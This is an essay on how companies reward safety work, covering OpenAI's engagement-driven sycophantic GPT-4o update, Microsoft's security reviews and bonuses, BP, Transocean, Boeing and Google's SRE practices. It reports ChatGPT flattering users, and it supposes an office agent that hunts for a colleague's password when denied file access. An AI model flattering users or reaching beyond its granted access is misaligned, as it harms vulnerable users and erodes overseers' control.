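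*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's audience in detail in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at first because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important metric. Four employees said that users given the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return every day.

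Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the problem was already known and could be measured.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours, on Monday. But it restored a March version, called GG, that also flattered people. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

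The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot have caused most of these cases. No one can be sure how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy.

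GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

Some users found the safer model cold. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff, saying OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether people return, because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

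Wong's answer is partly reasonable. A goal for daily users counts people rather than hours, and a company can meet it by attracting new customers. But OpenAI had reason to be careful with the goal. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may simply use it more. The New York Times article doesn't mention whether anyone's bonus depended on the 5%.

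The promise was about what can stop a launch, so a usage goal doesn't break it. The best later evidence of whether OpenAI has kept it is Constantin's report that in September 2026 the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed its internal safety tests. By that account, a bad test result can stop a release. The harder part of the promise was to stop a release when experienced testers are uneasy, even if test results and users favour it, and the decision on Astra did not require that.

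### Why fair reviews are not enough

Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times describes the testers' pay or performance reviews. But even if every tester who noticed the flattery had received the highest rating and a large bonus, HH would still have been released, because the launch decision depended on how other people interpreted the trial.

A launch test can also block the most useful safety work. Suppose a safety team at a social network develops five fixes, which would remove 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of harm. Because harmful posts are popular, the fixes would also reduce engagement, by 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5% respectively. If the company rejects any fix that reduces engagement by more than 0.25%, it will launch only the two weakest and remove 6 units of harm of a possible 30. Giving the engineers fair credit for all five fixes would not change the result for users.

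Hao reports that Facebook's policy team blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. The model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A former researcher said the changes the policy team demanded would have left the model with no effect on the problem. A spokesperson for Joel Kaplan, who ran the policy team, denied that there was a pattern of such behaviour.

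User trials can also miss rare harms. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If a trial gave 100,000 people the old version and 100,000 a new version that raised that share by a tenth, the company would expect 70 cases in the first group and 77 in the second, a difference well within chance variation. If the new version also raised the share of people returning daily from 50% to 51%, that would be 1,000 extra people, far too many to attribute to chance. The trial would show a clear benefit and no detectable harm, even if its designers had looked for the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

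The obvious remedy is to let someone stop a launch based on expert judgement, as OpenAI promised, but testers can be wrong too. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before, and it has not published how often testers had misgivings about a version that turned out to be fine. That figure matters because a veto would delay many good updates if testers object to almost everything, whereas ignoring testers who rarely object is reckless. OpenAI could find out by recording each objection before launch and checking a few months later whether it was right, which would also show managers which testers deserve credit.

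## Microsoft: security in every employee's performance review

In August 2024, Microsoft made security work part of every employee's performance review, for salespeople as well as engineers. This is much broader than a record of testers' objections, which would help managers give credit to a few specialists. No other company that builds AI is known to have tried the idea on this scale.

Security, the protection of computer systems and data from attackers, overlaps with AI safety, for example in preventing model theft. In both fields, people get little credit for preventing harm. The main difference is that people know much more about what works in security. Security engineers agree that a company should regularly replace its cryptographic keys, but AI researchers have no equally settled way to make a model honest. Microsoft's experience is therefore most relevant to safety work with an established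 procedure, such as limiting which passwords an AI agent can use.

### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, two months after Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, hackers working for China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. These figures come from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

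When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for government and corporate accounts too. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and never finished the system that would have replaced them automatically. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key when the review ended.

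This looks like the "grace period" that Repenning and Sterman saw in factories that put off maintenance. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and described "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It interviewed Google, Amazon and Oracle, and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison makes its verdict on culture more convincing than the NTSB's verdict on Uber, which had none.

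Two of its recommendations concern incentives and protected resources. It recommended that Microsoft publish a plan with dates for security reforms and hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority than security work until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for resources.

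Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had given similar advice in 2002, when he told the whole staff that if new features and security conflict, "we need to choose security". The review board concluded that the company had drifted from this principle.

### What the review asks of employees

Microsoft had already started its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme of security repairs, in November 2023. In May 2024, a month after the review board published its report, Microsoft declared security its top priority. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* presents the August change to performance reviews as the next step.

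Kathleen Hogan, Microsoft's chief people officer, announced the change in a memo. If staff faced a trade-off, she wrote, "the answer is clear and simple: security above all else". Gates had given almost the same instruction 22 years earlier and it had not lasted, so there was little reason to expect much from the words alone, but this time Microsoft also linked security to pay.

Microsoft employees set their priorities and discuss their results with a manager in a process called Connect. According to GeekWire, security became a "core priority" for everyone at both stages, so each employee has to say what they will do for security and later account for what they did. TechRadar's *Microsoft makes security a ‘core priority’ for all employees* adds that staff must show they have made security changes with some impact. For example, an engineer might report removing old passwords from a program's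 code.

Managers then consider the answer when deciding promotions, merit-based pay rises and bonuses. The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*, which reproduces a report by The Verge, quotes an internal FAQ that calls security work "a key input for managers in determining impact and recommending rewards". Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* says the penalty is for failing to be proactive, so an employee who only avoids causing a breach may not have done enough.

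Microsoft's rule applies to individual reviews, so it can reward a person's own security work, unlike Facebook's 2019 bonus change, which used a company-wide rating. But security is only "a key input" with no fixed weight, so the manager decides how much it counts. That manager often also wants a feature finished by a deadline, and can praise an engineer's security work while giving the larger reward to a colleague who shipped on time.

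Asking every employee about security has some merit, because anyone in a company can open a malicious attachment. But some employees have little to report. An event planner may have nothing to write except that she completed her training and locked her laptop, and her manager may not know what a better answer would look like. Hogan wrote in her memo that the priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", which suggests that she expected people to treat it as one. The memo cannot show how managers used the answers.

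### How much executives can lose

Executives have a more exact rule. In its October 2025 proxy statement, Microsoft reports that it added security as a separate category of executive bonuses for the financial year from July 2024 to June 2025. For the chief executive, Satya Nadella, security determines 10% of the annual cash bonus. The independent directors can rate him anywhere from 0% to 200% in the category, and they gave him 140%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so the parts come to:

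| Part of Nadella's bonus | Weight | Rating | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1,050,000 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

Security was his lowest operational rating, but it still paid 40% more than the target. If the directors had given him zero for security, he would have lost $1.05 million, or about 1% of his $96.4 million total pay for the year.

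For the other four executives named in the proxy statement, half the cash bonus depends on operational results in the same categories, including security. Three of them received an overall operational rating of 156.67%, which is consistent with three equally weighted ratings. If the weights are equal, the security rating determines about a sixth of their cash bonus.

Most of their pay comes in shares, however, and security is not a direct factor in those awards. Nadella's annual share award has a target value of $50 million. The number of shares he gets depends on four measures of revenue growth, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large American companies. Growth in Xbox content and services revenue has a weight of 15%. If that weight applied throughout the award's three years, Xbox would determine $7.5 million of the target, ten times as much as security does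 through the cash bonus.

Microsoft's results give little support to the argument that the share award rewards security indirectly because a company with poor security loses customers. The award period from July 2022 to June 2025 included the Exchange Online intrusion, a second intrusion, by Russian intelligence, that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, and the review board's verdict. Microsoft's shares still did well enough for executives to receive the maximum adjustment, which multiplied the award by 1.5. The breaches may have hurt Microsoft, but not enough to reduce that adjustment.

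The directors can cut a bonus by more than the formula would. In 2024 Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and the directors cut it to $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have received. The cut was several times what the worst possible security rating would have cost him a year later. But it came after a public scandal, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an executive who neglected security without causing one.

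In October 2026 Microsoft proposed total pay of $90.6 million for Nadella, about 6% less than the year before. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report in The Information that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had reduced his cash bonus.

### Counting engineers and counting results

Microsoft says it has devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, which it calls the largest cybersecurity project in history. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is $6.8 billion of labour annually. The figure measures only effort. Thousands of people probably gave part of their time, and the total depends on what their managers chose to count as security work. It also doesn't show that the time was protected from other demands.

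Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that 50,000 employees had taken part in Microsoft's Security Academy. Training figures like this have the same limitation, because someone can finish a course and go on writing unsafe code.

Most of the reasons Microsoft gave for Nadella's 140% are of this type. They include leading the initiative, starting a security programme with European governments and helping more than 700 rural hospitals with their security. Microsoft also cited "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the initiative, such as better protection of its identity systems, but it gave no numbers for this alongside the rating and did not cite a fall in successful attacks.

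Data on the state of particular controls would be more useful. For example, the share of signing keys that a system replaces automatically is a leading indicator directly relevant to the 2023 intrusion, and an engineer can't improve it by attending a course.

### Did security improve?

In July 2025, eleven months after Hogan's memo, hackers broke into hundreds of SharePoint servers, which organisations use to store and share documents. The victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft had released a patch earlier that month, but attackers found a way around it. Microsoft issued emergency updates and attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. Nadella's 140% was for the year that ended on 30 June, before the attacks.

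The incomplete patch is weak evidence that the new reviews failed. Employees wrote it while the rule was in force, but Microsoft issues hundreds of patches, and the vulnerable software was much older than the rule.

Counting incidents over several years would not settle the question either. The number of attacks depends partly on how hard foreign governments try, and old mistakes can surface years later. The hackers in 2023 used a seven-year-old key. Better detection also raises the count. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs, which the Cyber Safety Review Board said cloud providers should give everyone for free. If the true number of intrusions fell from ten a year to six while the share discovered rose from a half to five-sixths, the official count would stay at five. A bonus for fewer reported incidents would distort the count further,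 as bonuses for low injury rates do.

Robert Joyce (2024), a member of the review board, gave a more favourable view in *Cyber Safety Review Board*. He wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old, insecure technology and improve its basic security. He posted this in April 2024, four months before the review rule. If he was right, Microsoft was already improving without the rule, which makes any later improvement harder to credit to it.

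Microsoft also introduced the rule for everyone at once, alongside a security programme involving 34,000 engineers. If security has improved since, the programme is a more likely cause than the review question. Microsoft could have learned more by introducing the rule in half its divisions first and comparing how quickly each half fixed known flaws.

The review board recommended that the US government's cybersecurity agency check every year which protections the major cloud providers have in place and publish the results. These checks could show whether Microsoft had caught up with its competitors, but not whether the performance reviews were the reason.

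It is unclear whether the requirement still applies to every employee in late 2026. The October 2025 proxy statement shows that security, including a "security mindset culture", still counted for executives in the financial year ending June 2025, but executives have a separate scheme.

### A review question for AI researchers

An AI company could ask a similar question of a narrower group, such as the people who train models or decide when to release them. The wording would matter a great deal.

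Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each train an AI agent to do office work. The company requires 40 safety tests, and both agents pass them all. Ana finishes on time, but Ben spends another two weeks looking for problems the tests don't cover. He discovers that when his agent lacks permission to open a file, it searches for a colleague's password. He corrects the training, adds a test for the behaviour and finishes three weeks late.

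A bad criterion would be "percentage of safety tests passed at the first attempt", although it is easy to measure. Ana scores 100%. Ben scores 40 out of 41, or about 98%, because he added a test that his own agent failed. He would have scored 100% without it, so the criterion penalises the most valuable work either of them did.

A better question would be "What was the most serious way your work could have caused harm, how did you look for it, and what did you do about what you found?" Ben has a specific answer and a test that a colleague can rerun, while Ana can only list checks that somebody else designed. The manager should give Ben credit even if his two weeks turn up nothing, as long as his search would probably have caught the fault if it existed. Otherwise researchers have a reason to exaggerate small faults, or to leave easy ones in place until review time.

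The better question takes more time to assess. A manager may not understand the test, or may be annoyed about the three weeks. Someone from a safety team who is outside the launch's reporting line could review the answers instead. With 1,000 researchers, two reviews a year and two hours for each answer, that would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Checking a random tenth would take 400 hours. The reviewer should spend most of that time rerunning tests and little of it judging the prose, since any researcher can now have an AI model write a convincing account of how careful they were.

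## BP, Transocean and Boeing: bonuses tied to safety

Microsoft bases 10% of its chief executive's cash bonus on security. BP gave safety the same weight in the bonus scheme at its oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people. Oil, drilling and aircraft companies have tied bonuses to safety for much longer than AI companies have, so there is a record of what they measured and what happened afterwards.

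### Texas City: paying for fewer injuries

The explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a distillation tower, flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), "cost leadership" determined half of the refinery's bonus and safety determined 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety metric in the formula was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, a rate that excludes deaths.

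After the accident, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. Like Hopkins, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, from process safety, which covers releases of dangerous materials or energy that can kill many people at once. Process safety depends on things like corrosion checks, working alarms and sound equipment. The panel found that BP had greatly improved its personal safety and had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were under control.

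In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there that year, two of them in a process accident in September. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP raised the site's bonuses anyway. Its senior safety manager for refining said that executives had considered stepping in further but did not because the injury rate had improved, so the metric affected oversight as well as pay.

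People at the refinery knew about the danger. Consultants who surveyed the staff in late 2004 heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. Injuries counted for or against a manager straight away, while the effects of skipped maintenance might come "on someone else's watch". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

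Until 2003, the bonus formula at Texas City also included a leading indicator, the share of process-safety action items (fixes called for in audits and accident investigations) that staff had closed. After BP dropped the indicator, the closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the removal. BP was also cutting budgets at the time, which could have slowed the fixes under any formula, and staff may have closed some items on paper without making the fix. Still, the fall is some evidence that staff respond when a bonus rewards preventive work.

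Giving safety more weight in the bonus would probably have made little difference, because it would only have increased the reward for a low injury rate, which the refinery already had. The bonus was also only one of several causes. The refinery had cut its capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. BP "strongly disagreed" with the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions about its culture, according to Pitcher (2007), and Baker's panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

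### Transocean's best year

The drilling contractor Transocean had a more elaborate bonus formula with a similar flaw. On 20 April 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The next spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked it to explain more fully the basis for the statement.

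Two safety rates together determined 25% of Transocean executives' cash bonus, according to the company's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual filing. One was the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked. The other was based on a score for how bad each incident could have been, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The managers responsible for a rig scored its incidents, and the company reviewed their scores.

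| Year | Incident rate | Severity score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The severity score for 2008 uses the method Transocean adopted in 2009. Under the older method it was 34.0, which would have made 2008 look better than 2010.

Both rates improved every year while the number of deaths more than quadrupled. Unlike BP's metric, they included deaths, but deaths hardly affected them. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 corresponds to about 150 incidents, at most nine of them deaths. Severity points for the year totalled 7,133. Nine deaths at 30 points each would add 270, less than 4% of the total, and if Transocean scored the explosion as a single incident, it added only 30. Neither rate had a category for a lost rig or an oil spill.

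Under the formula, a death reduced an executive's bonus very little. Chief executive Steven Newman had a target bonus of 100% of his $900,000 salary. Over a full year at that salary, one more death would have cut his bonus by about $1,900 through the incident rate and $2,200 through the severity score.

The formula would have paid 115% of the target for safety. Newman recommended paying nothing for the incident rate, and the board's compensation committee agreed, which reduced the safety payout to 67.4% of the target. The committee had also overridden the formula in 2008 and 2009 because of deaths. In 2009 it paid executives no bonus, partly to increase their incentive to avoid "future fatal accidents" (quoted in Fortune, 2011). Transocean had described that year's incident rate as its "best-ever" too. The committee had to override the safety metric three years in a row, so the metric wasn't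 measuring what the directors cared about.

After several days of bad publicity, five executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. *Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011) reports that they gave more than $250,000 of a combined $898,282 in bonuses, and that their total pay after the gift was $19.3 million. The committee had meanwhile raised Newman's salary to $1.1 million and the target value of his yearly share award from $5.4 million to $6.6 million. The increase in his share award alone was more than four times the $250,000 that Transocean stated as the minimum size of the donation.

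### Boeing after the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and Boeing had no record that they had opened it.

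Seven weeks later, a panel of experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a review of Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, so the panel was not investigating the door plug. The panel held more than 250 interviews and found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Many employees did not understand Boeing's safety procedures or were unsure how to report a concern. The panel also examined the unit whose engineers approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through the engineers' pay and furlough rankings.

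In March 2024, Boeing made a change to its bonuses that lasted a year. In the unit that builds airliners, it raised the share of bonuses based on operational results to 60% and judged those results only on safety and quality, Fortune (2024) reported. Employees also had to complete safety and quality training to qualify for any payout, according to Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout to be based on safety* (2024).

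| Bonus year | Financial weight | Operational weight | What the operational part measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25% | Quality, production stability, employee safety, climate, diversity |
| 2024 | 40% | 60% | Work done out of sequence, rework, repairs to finished aircraft, injuries |
| 2025 | 80% | 20% | Safety, and progress on the business plan |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025). The 2025 weights apply to a single score for the whole company, which Boeing said would unify the workforce. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) says this score governs payouts for top executives and much of the staff. Boeing still considers how each leader oversees safety when it rates individuals. But for workers who assemble 737s, the weight of safety and quality in the company's part of the bonus fell from 60% to less than 20%, a year after Boeing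 raised it.

The 2024 metrics were better than an injury rate because they covered the product. Out-of-sequence work and rework are both warning signs of a badly built aircraft. The metrics can also be gamed, because a bonus for less rework rewards both building the aircraft properly the first time and making repairs without recording them. The rivet repair that led to the missing bolts was itself rework. Boeing has since added random audits of removed parts, which would help if the auditors also look for unrecorded removals.

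The airliner unit earned 72% of its target for 2023, according to The Columbian, but 0% for 2024. Boeing also had a strike and heavy losses in 2024, so the zero is weak evidence of how much safety counted. David Calhoun, the outgoing chief executive, got no annual bonus for 2023 or 2024, although Fortune (2024) valued his 2023 pay at $32.7 million. Boeing cut executives' 2024 share awards by 22%, to match the fall in its share price since the accident. The cut mostly prevented a windfall rather than penalising them, because awards of the same dollar value would have bought more shares at the lower price.

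Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, the most since 2018, according to Boeing (2026). By 2026, the FAA had also given it back limited authority to issue airworthiness certificates, and Boeing had introduced staff reviews that consider how people do their work. It is hard to credit the 60% weight with any of this, because over the same period Boeing replaced its chief executive, added inspections at a major supplier and worked under closer FAA supervision.

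### Why a bonus can reward silence

Suppose a factory deducts $1,000 from a supervisor's bonus for each recorded injury. His area has ten hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of injuring someone this year. Fixing each hazard takes him three hours of unpaid time, which he values at $50 an hour. Fixing all ten would prevent one injury on average, so preventing one injury costs him $1,500.

He could also wait until somebody gets hurt and talk them out of reporting it. This takes an hour, and there is a 5% chance that the company finds out and fines him $5,000. Hiding one injury therefore costs him $50 for his time plus an expected $250 in fines, or $300 in total.

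| Deduction per recorded injury | Net gain from preventing one | Net gain from hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$500 | $700 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $1,700 |

Doubling the deduction doesn't make prevention worthwhile for a supervisor who can hide whatever injuries occur. Preventing an injury saves him only the $300 that hiding it would have cost, however large the deduction is. The company would have to raise the chance of catching him from 5% to 29% to make him indifferent. Real supervisors have consciences, and some injuries are too serious to hide. The temptation is greatest for minor injuries, which make up most of the injuries counted in an injury rate.

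In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14% rewarded behaviour such as reporting hazards. (OSHA is the federal workplace safety regulator.) Nearly 70% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour. Several experts told the GAO that rewards for low rates may discourage reporting, but it found little research on the question. Its review is therefore good evidence that the incentive is widespread, but weak evidence on how many injuries go unreported because of it.

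Recorded injuries can fall far short of actual injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction project with medical claims to the project's shared insurer. Contractors whose workers rated the safety climate as poor had left 81% of eligible injuries out of the log, compared with 47% for those with a good climate. The study did not test bonuses, and 38 contractors on one project are a small sample. But if companies with a poor safety climate also record the smallest share of their injuries, a bonus based on injury rates may reward less safe companies.

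### Earnings pressure and executive pay

Safety bonuses also compete with stronger financial incentives. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from individual American workplaces to their parent companies' profits. Injury and illness rates were about 5% to 15% higher when a company met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts than when it missed them or beat them comfortably. For a company with 10,000 workers and a usual rate of 4 injuries per 100, this would mean another 20 to 60 injuries a year.

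Companies that just reached the forecast also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The difference was larger where unions were weaker and where injuries had less effect on a company's insurance premiums. One would expect this pattern if managers save money at the expense of safety to reach a target.

The study was not a randomised experiment, though, so companies that just reach a profit forecast may differ from the others in other ways. For example, a surge in orders could raise both profits and overtime. The injury figures also come from employers, so if companies under pressure hide more injuries, the true difference is larger than the reported difference.

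There is less evidence on whether linking executives' pay to safety reduces harm. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation*, followed companies in the S&P 500. After a company added social or environmental criteria to executive pay, its emissions tended to fall and it tended to take up more social and environmental initiatives. Safety was only one of many goals in these criteria, so the result cannot show how a safety bonus affects accidents. Companies may also add such criteria when they have already decided to improve, so the change in pay may not have caused the improvement.

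Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined the pay disclosures of the S&P 100, a group of large US companies. They found that outsiders could rarely tell whether executives had earned the part of their bonuses tied to social and environmental goals. Transocean's filing is unusual because it has enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation, but the company disclosed most of that detail only after the SEC asked for it.

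Fatal industrial accidents are also too rare for most companies to tell from their own accident records alone whether a safety bonus works. Suppose a bonus halved a company's chance of a major explosion from 2% a year to 1%. Its chance of going ten years without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%, so most companies would see no explosion in that time with or without the bonus.

### Better metrics, rewards for reporting and delayed pay

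Companies could respond to these failures by paying for leading indicators. The most direct support comes from Texas City, where the closure rate fell after BP stopped paying for it. However, this is only one site, and other changes were under way there. The consultants there also warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which people complete a task on paper and stop thinking about the risk. A company that pays for closed items therefore needs someone to inspect a sample of the repairs.

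Another is to reward people for reporting. In 2018, OSHA said that employers may keep bonuses for low injury rates if they take steps to ensure that workers feel free to report, such as also rewarding them for identifying hazards. In the factory example, the company could cancel the $1,000 deduction for any injury that the supervisor reports within a day. He would then gain nothing by hiding an injury, but the bonus would also no longer give him a reason to prevent one, so the company would have to reward hazard repairs separately.

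More reports do not guarantee more safety. In 2004, the year before its March 2005 explosion, BP's Texas City refinery expanded a programme in which staff recorded 48,000 safety observations in a year. These mostly concerned how individuals behaved at work, and the programme did not typically examine equipment or management.

If a company defers pay for long enough, it can still withhold the money when harm appears after the managers responsible have moved on. Texas City's deep cuts in capital spending ended in 2000, so a bonus deferred for three years would have reached the managers responsible well before the 2005 explosion. Calhoun's $21 million award from 2023 has a longer schedule, with ten annual instalments after he leaves Boeing.

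Most deferred pay depends on the share price, which falls after some accidents but not others. Transocean's 2008 share awards paid nothing because its three-year shareholder returns were among the worst in its peer group. Microsoft's executives received the maximum adjustment despite two serious intrusions. There is no good evidence that deferring pay by itself prevents industrial accidents.

A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already handed over. The clawbacks that American stock exchanges require apply when a company has to correct its accounts, so an explosion would not trigger one. The research on clawbacks also concerns accounting. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan and colleagues, 2015) found that companies which adopted clawbacks voluntarily did less to inflate their profits through accounting choices but more through real decisions,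 such as cutting research spending, and the total amount of manipulation did not fall. This is another example of the multitask problem, and a safety clawback could have the same effect if it covered only one kind of failure.

A company could tie a safety clawback to a decision instead of an accident. For example, an AI company could recover the bonus of an executive who released a model before its safety tests were complete, even if no harm followed. The company could establish the early release from its own records.

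## Google's reliability engineers: time protected by rule

Google reserves time for prevention for its site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. This requires only a record of how people spend their hours, not a safety metric like the ones BP and Transocean used to set bonuses, which missed the main danger.

Site reliability engineers (SREs) face much the same conflict as safety teams. Developers want to launch features, while the people who answer the alarms would prefer that nothing changed, since changes to a running system cause about 70% of outages. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its 2016 handbook, describes the usual result in the industry. Operations staff add launch reviews with a check for every problem that ever caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates",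 which escape review. An AI company that reviews only major models gives its developers the same reason to call a model a minor update.

### Half the week for prevention

Google caps the operational work of its site reliability engineers, such as answering alarms, handling requests and doing manual tasks, at 50% of their time. The rest goes to engineering projects, most of which make the service more reliable or automate the routine work, which Google calls "toil". Restarting a crashed server by hand is toil, while fixing the bug that crashes it is engineering. Google's chapter *Eliminating Toil* warns that toil can quickly fill all of everyone's time if nobody limits it.

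Google surveys its SREs quarterly to measure toil. The engineers estimate their own toil, so the reported average of 33% is approximate. Some reported none and others 80%. Because toil comes in bursts, Google applies the cap to an average over several quarters or a year. Senior SRE managers also review every team regularly against a fixed set of criteria, according to Google's *Part II. Practices*.

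Some toil is unavoidable. In each rotation, a typical SRE spends one week on call and another as backup. In a team of six, that is two weeks in six, or 33% of each person's time. In a team of four it would be 50%, which is all the toil the cap allows. The cap therefore implies a minimum team size. Hospitals have tried setting minimum staffing more directly, for infection control.

When a team exceeds the cap, managers reassign bugs and requests to the product's developers and put them on call until the SREs' load falls to 50%. Google may also add staff to the team without giving it more to run. The advantage of sending work back is that developers who write bad software have to spend their own time dealing with it. By contrast, when OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, the shortage set back only that team.

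Google also promises the 50% rule to new hires, and SREs' careers depend on using the time well. *Eliminating Toil* warns them that "you can't make a career out of grunge", and TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* reports that Google rewards SREs for doing engineering work on services. SREs therefore have less reason to give reserved hours back to release work than the worker in the earlier example, who wanted to do so because release work paid better.

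### The error budget

The cap protects SREs' time but doesn't stop a product team from releasing unreliable software. For that, Google uses an error budget, which Google's *Embracing Risk* describes in steps:

1. Product managers set a target for the service, for example that it should work 99.9% of the time.
2. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may fail for 43.2 of them.
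3. A monitoring system that belongs to neither side measures the failures.
4. While some of the budget is left, the product team can release new software.
5. When the budget runs out, new releases stop until the service is reliable enough again.

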